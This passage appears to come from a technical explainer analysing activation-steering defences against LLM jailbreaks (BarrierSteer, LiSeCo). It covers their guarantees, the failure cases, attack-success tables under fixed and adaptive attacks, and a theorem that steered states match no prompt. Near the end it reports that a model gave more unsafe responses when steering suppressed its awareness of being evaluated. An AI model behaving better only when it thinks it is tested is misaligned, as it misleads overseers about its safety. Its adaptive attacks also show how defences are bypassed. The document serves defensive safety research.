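The correction cancels all movement towards the unsafe side, adds a little movement away from it, and leaves movement parallel to the boundary unchanged. Under LiSeCo's rule, the state would stop at the nearest boundary point, (1.5, 0.5), where B is 0.

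The outcome depends heavily on the previous state's position and on whether the boundary is straight. In the last row of the table, the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, so B = x² + y² − 1.

| Barrier | Previous state | Proposed state | State after correction | B after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | (0.5, 0.5), safe | (2, 1), unsafe | (0.95, −0.05) | 1.1, safe |
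| Straight | (2, 2), unsafe | (2.5, 1.5), unsafe | (2.4, 1.4) | −1.8, unsafe |
| Curved | (−1.1, 0), safe | (0.5, 0), unsafe | (0.5, 0) | −0.75, unsafe |

In the second row, the state starts outside the safe set, and the correction only reduces the violation from 2 to 1.8. This can happen at the beginning of an answer. The published algorithm takes both the first state and the one "before" it from the prompt, so u₀ is zero, and with a straight boundary the first correction removes only a fraction α of any violation.

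In the third row, the state jumps from one side of the disc to a point beyond its centre. There, B increases in the direction of travel, so u₀ already satisfies the condition and the method changes nothing, even though the state is well inside the unsafe region. A rule that moved the state to the nearest safe point would have worked in all three cases, although finding that point is harder when the boundary comes from a neural network.

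### What Theorem 1 establishes

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the correction satisfies the barrier condition for the merged barrier. Under the assumed local dynamics, a state in the learned safe set therefore stays there, and a state outside it moves back toward it, with the violation shrinking by a factor of e^(−α) per step.

The second part matters most in practice, because the method acts only when a state is already outside the set. With α = 0.01, the violation shrinks by 1% per token. Even if the corrections accumulate, halving it takes 69 tokens, enough for several sentences. LiSeCo uses simpler algebra but gives a stronger guarantee about the latent space, because its edit puts the vector inside the allowed region at once.

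The table compares the theorem with the four premises.

| Premise | Role in Theorem 1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Conclusion: states stay in the learned set or move towards it | Depends on the local dynamics; a state may remain outside |
| Meaning | None; needed to interpret a non-negative barrier as harmless text | Assumed, on the basis of labelled examples |
| Fidelity | Assumption: near the current state, the one-step model is accurate | The barriers are smooth by design; the accuracy of the model is assumed |
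| Cut | None; the theorem concerns only hidden states | Fails for one vector at one layer |

Fidelity is doubtful because the one-step model describes a transformer poorly. The layer-20 vector for the next token depends on the text so far and on the layers below, which an edit at layer 20 doesn't change, so the edit can affect that vector only by changing which token the transformer writes. Tran and colleagues don't claim that the one-step model describes a whole trajectory, and their method rechecks the barrier at every token. But the third row of the example shows that one large step can make the correction fail, and the architecture doesn't keep steps between tokens small.

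Cut fails because a harmful request remains available to later attention layers at every earlier position. Self-repair may also offset part of the edit.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that their guarantees depend on the barriers capturing the intended safety property and apply to latent representations, without providing "strict worst-case guarantees for generated text."

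### Fixed and adapted attacks

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 kinds of harmful request and tested them on 80 others. The nine attack methods in the main test also appeared in training. A tenth attack, which adapts to the defended model, appeared only in the test. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

| | Fixed attacks: no defence | Fixed: SaP | Fixed: BarrierSteer | Adapted attack: no defence | Adapted: SaP | Adapted: BarrierSteer |
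|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 24.8 |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated harmful responses to the fixed attacks, which used requests absent from the barriers' training data. SaP's harmful-response rates were much higher on Llama2 and Ministral than in its own paper, but lower on Qwen. Tran and colleagues note that they trained and tested SaP differently, separating training and test requests more strictly.

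The results on the fixed attacks also support a modest guarantee about the model's text, without any assumption about its hidden states. For each method, none of the 80 test prompts produced a response from Gemma that the classifier judged harmful. If the prompts are independent, the rate of such responses to new prompts from the same source is below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The adapted attack's harmful-response rate of 53% doesn't contradict this bound, because that attack doesn't come from the same source.

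The result for Gemma under the adapted attack also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and it depends on the choice of α. The paper gives α = 0.01 for its main comparison, but in its table of settings the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama appear under α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adapted attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral.

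A larger α can make the defence much stronger, but on Qwen the cost was severe:

| Qwen2-1.5B | Adapted attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62% | 28% | 56% |
| α = 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 56% |
| α = 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% |
| α = 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% |
| α = 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% |

At the strongest setting, the model refused most harmless prompts and lost more than half of its advantage over random guessing on MMLU, which has four options per question. Gemma's refusal rate, by contrast, barely changed with α, but stronger steering didn't reliably stop the adapted attack, which still succeeded 67% of the time at α = 1.

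Some damage can also fail to show up in MMLU scores. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 25% to 13% at α = 0.01. It fell just as far at α = 0.001 and with SaP, so the cause may be the shared procedure for editing layer 20 rather than the strength of the barriers.

### States that no prompt produces

The barriers are trained on hidden states that arise from real text, but an edit creates a new state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt could have produced that same state.

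Their proof builds on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The proof covers the usual form of steering, which adds a fixed vector v at every token position.

1. Take two prompts, and consider the squared distance between the steered activation of the first and the ordinary activation of the second. This distance is a function of the model's weights and v.
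2. If the network uses suitably smooth functions, the distance is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point.
3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. This one isn't zero everywhere, because when v is zero it measures the distance between two ordinary activations, which generally differ.
4. The probability that randomly drawn weights and a random v make the distance zero is therefore zero. A model with a limited prompt length has only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is zero as well.

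The result extends to models trained for a finite number of steps and to steering vectors calculated in the common way, as the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. Someone could deliberately choose v to create a match at one token, but a further theorem shows that the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorem alone implies little about safety because it rules out only exact matches. Adding a billionth to one coordinate would also produce a state that no prompt matches, and the model would behave as before. The distance between the steered state and the states that prompts can produce is what matters, and the evidence about it is experimental. Mishra and colleagues searched three models for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations and found none, with distances well above zero. Prompts built from the nearest tokens didn't reproduce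 the steered responses either.

The theorem doesn't directly cover LiSeCo or BarrierSteer, whose edits change with the state, but a simpler argument gives the same conclusion for LiSeCo. Every vector it corrects ends up with a probe score equal to one of the limits. Finitely many prompts produce finitely many scores, so for all but finitely many choices of limit, no prompt's vector has a score equal to the limit. BarrierSteer's corrections don't land on a fixed boundary, so this argument doesn't apply to them, but there is no reason to expect them to hit one of the isolated points that prompts produce.

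This creates a problem for Meaning. A barrier's value at an ordinary state is based on labelled examples of similar states. At an edited state, the value is an extrapolation, because nobody has labelled text that came from such states. The correction also follows the barrier's gradient, the direction in which its value rises fastest. Moving in that direction may make later layers write safer text, or it may mainly change the classifier's output. In most uses of a certified region, the empty space in the embedding gap causes only false alarms, but steering deliberately moves the model's hidden states into that space.

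The problem affects BarrierSteer's corrections more than its alarms. An edit at layer 20 does not change the lower layers, so the next state the barriers check is an ordinary activation of the text written so far. An engineer could therefore use only the alarm and have the model refuse to answer when it goes off. Chen and colleagues tried this with their polytope. It worked about as well as the best defences on Llama2, but on Ministral it reduced MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5% because the alarm also went off on harmless questions.

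An engineer could also collect text written under steering, label it and retrain the barriers on the edited states. The new barriers would edit states differently, so the training data would again be slightly out of date. Whether repeated retraining would converge is an empirical question, much as it is when recalibrating a planner whose actions change how pedestrians move.

### Why engineers may still want them

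These methods have practical advantages even without a guarantee for text. BarrierSteer adds little delay. On a set of test prompts, Qwen took 35 seconds to write its answers without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP. BarrierSteer also doesn't need a second language model to screen each answer, or retraining that changes the original weights. An operator can adjust α while the system is in use.

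Another advantage is that separately trained barriers can be merged. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on different categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. Qwen's rate of harmful responses was 22.8% without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier and 0.9% with all 14 merged. The formula for B ensures that the merged set lies inside every individual set, so adding a barrier never relaxes the existing conditions. However, the results with steering are for α = 1, the setting at which Qwen refused 77% of harmless prompts in the earlier test with different barriers.

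The benefit comes from the direction of each correction and the shape of the boundary, as well as from detection. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers only to trigger a fixed steering vector, the defence was much weaker. Replacing the neural barriers with linear ones raised the harmful-response rate in the 14-category test from 0.9% to 2.9%. Theorem 1 doesn't explain why the text improves, however.

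Finally, access to hidden states can reveal weaknesses that tests of outputs miss. Mishra and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. This gives the developer a reason to doubt that the good test scores would carry over to situations the model doesn't recognise as tests. By Mishra and colleagues' argument, though, it doesn't show that a user could get the same behaviour by typing a prompt.
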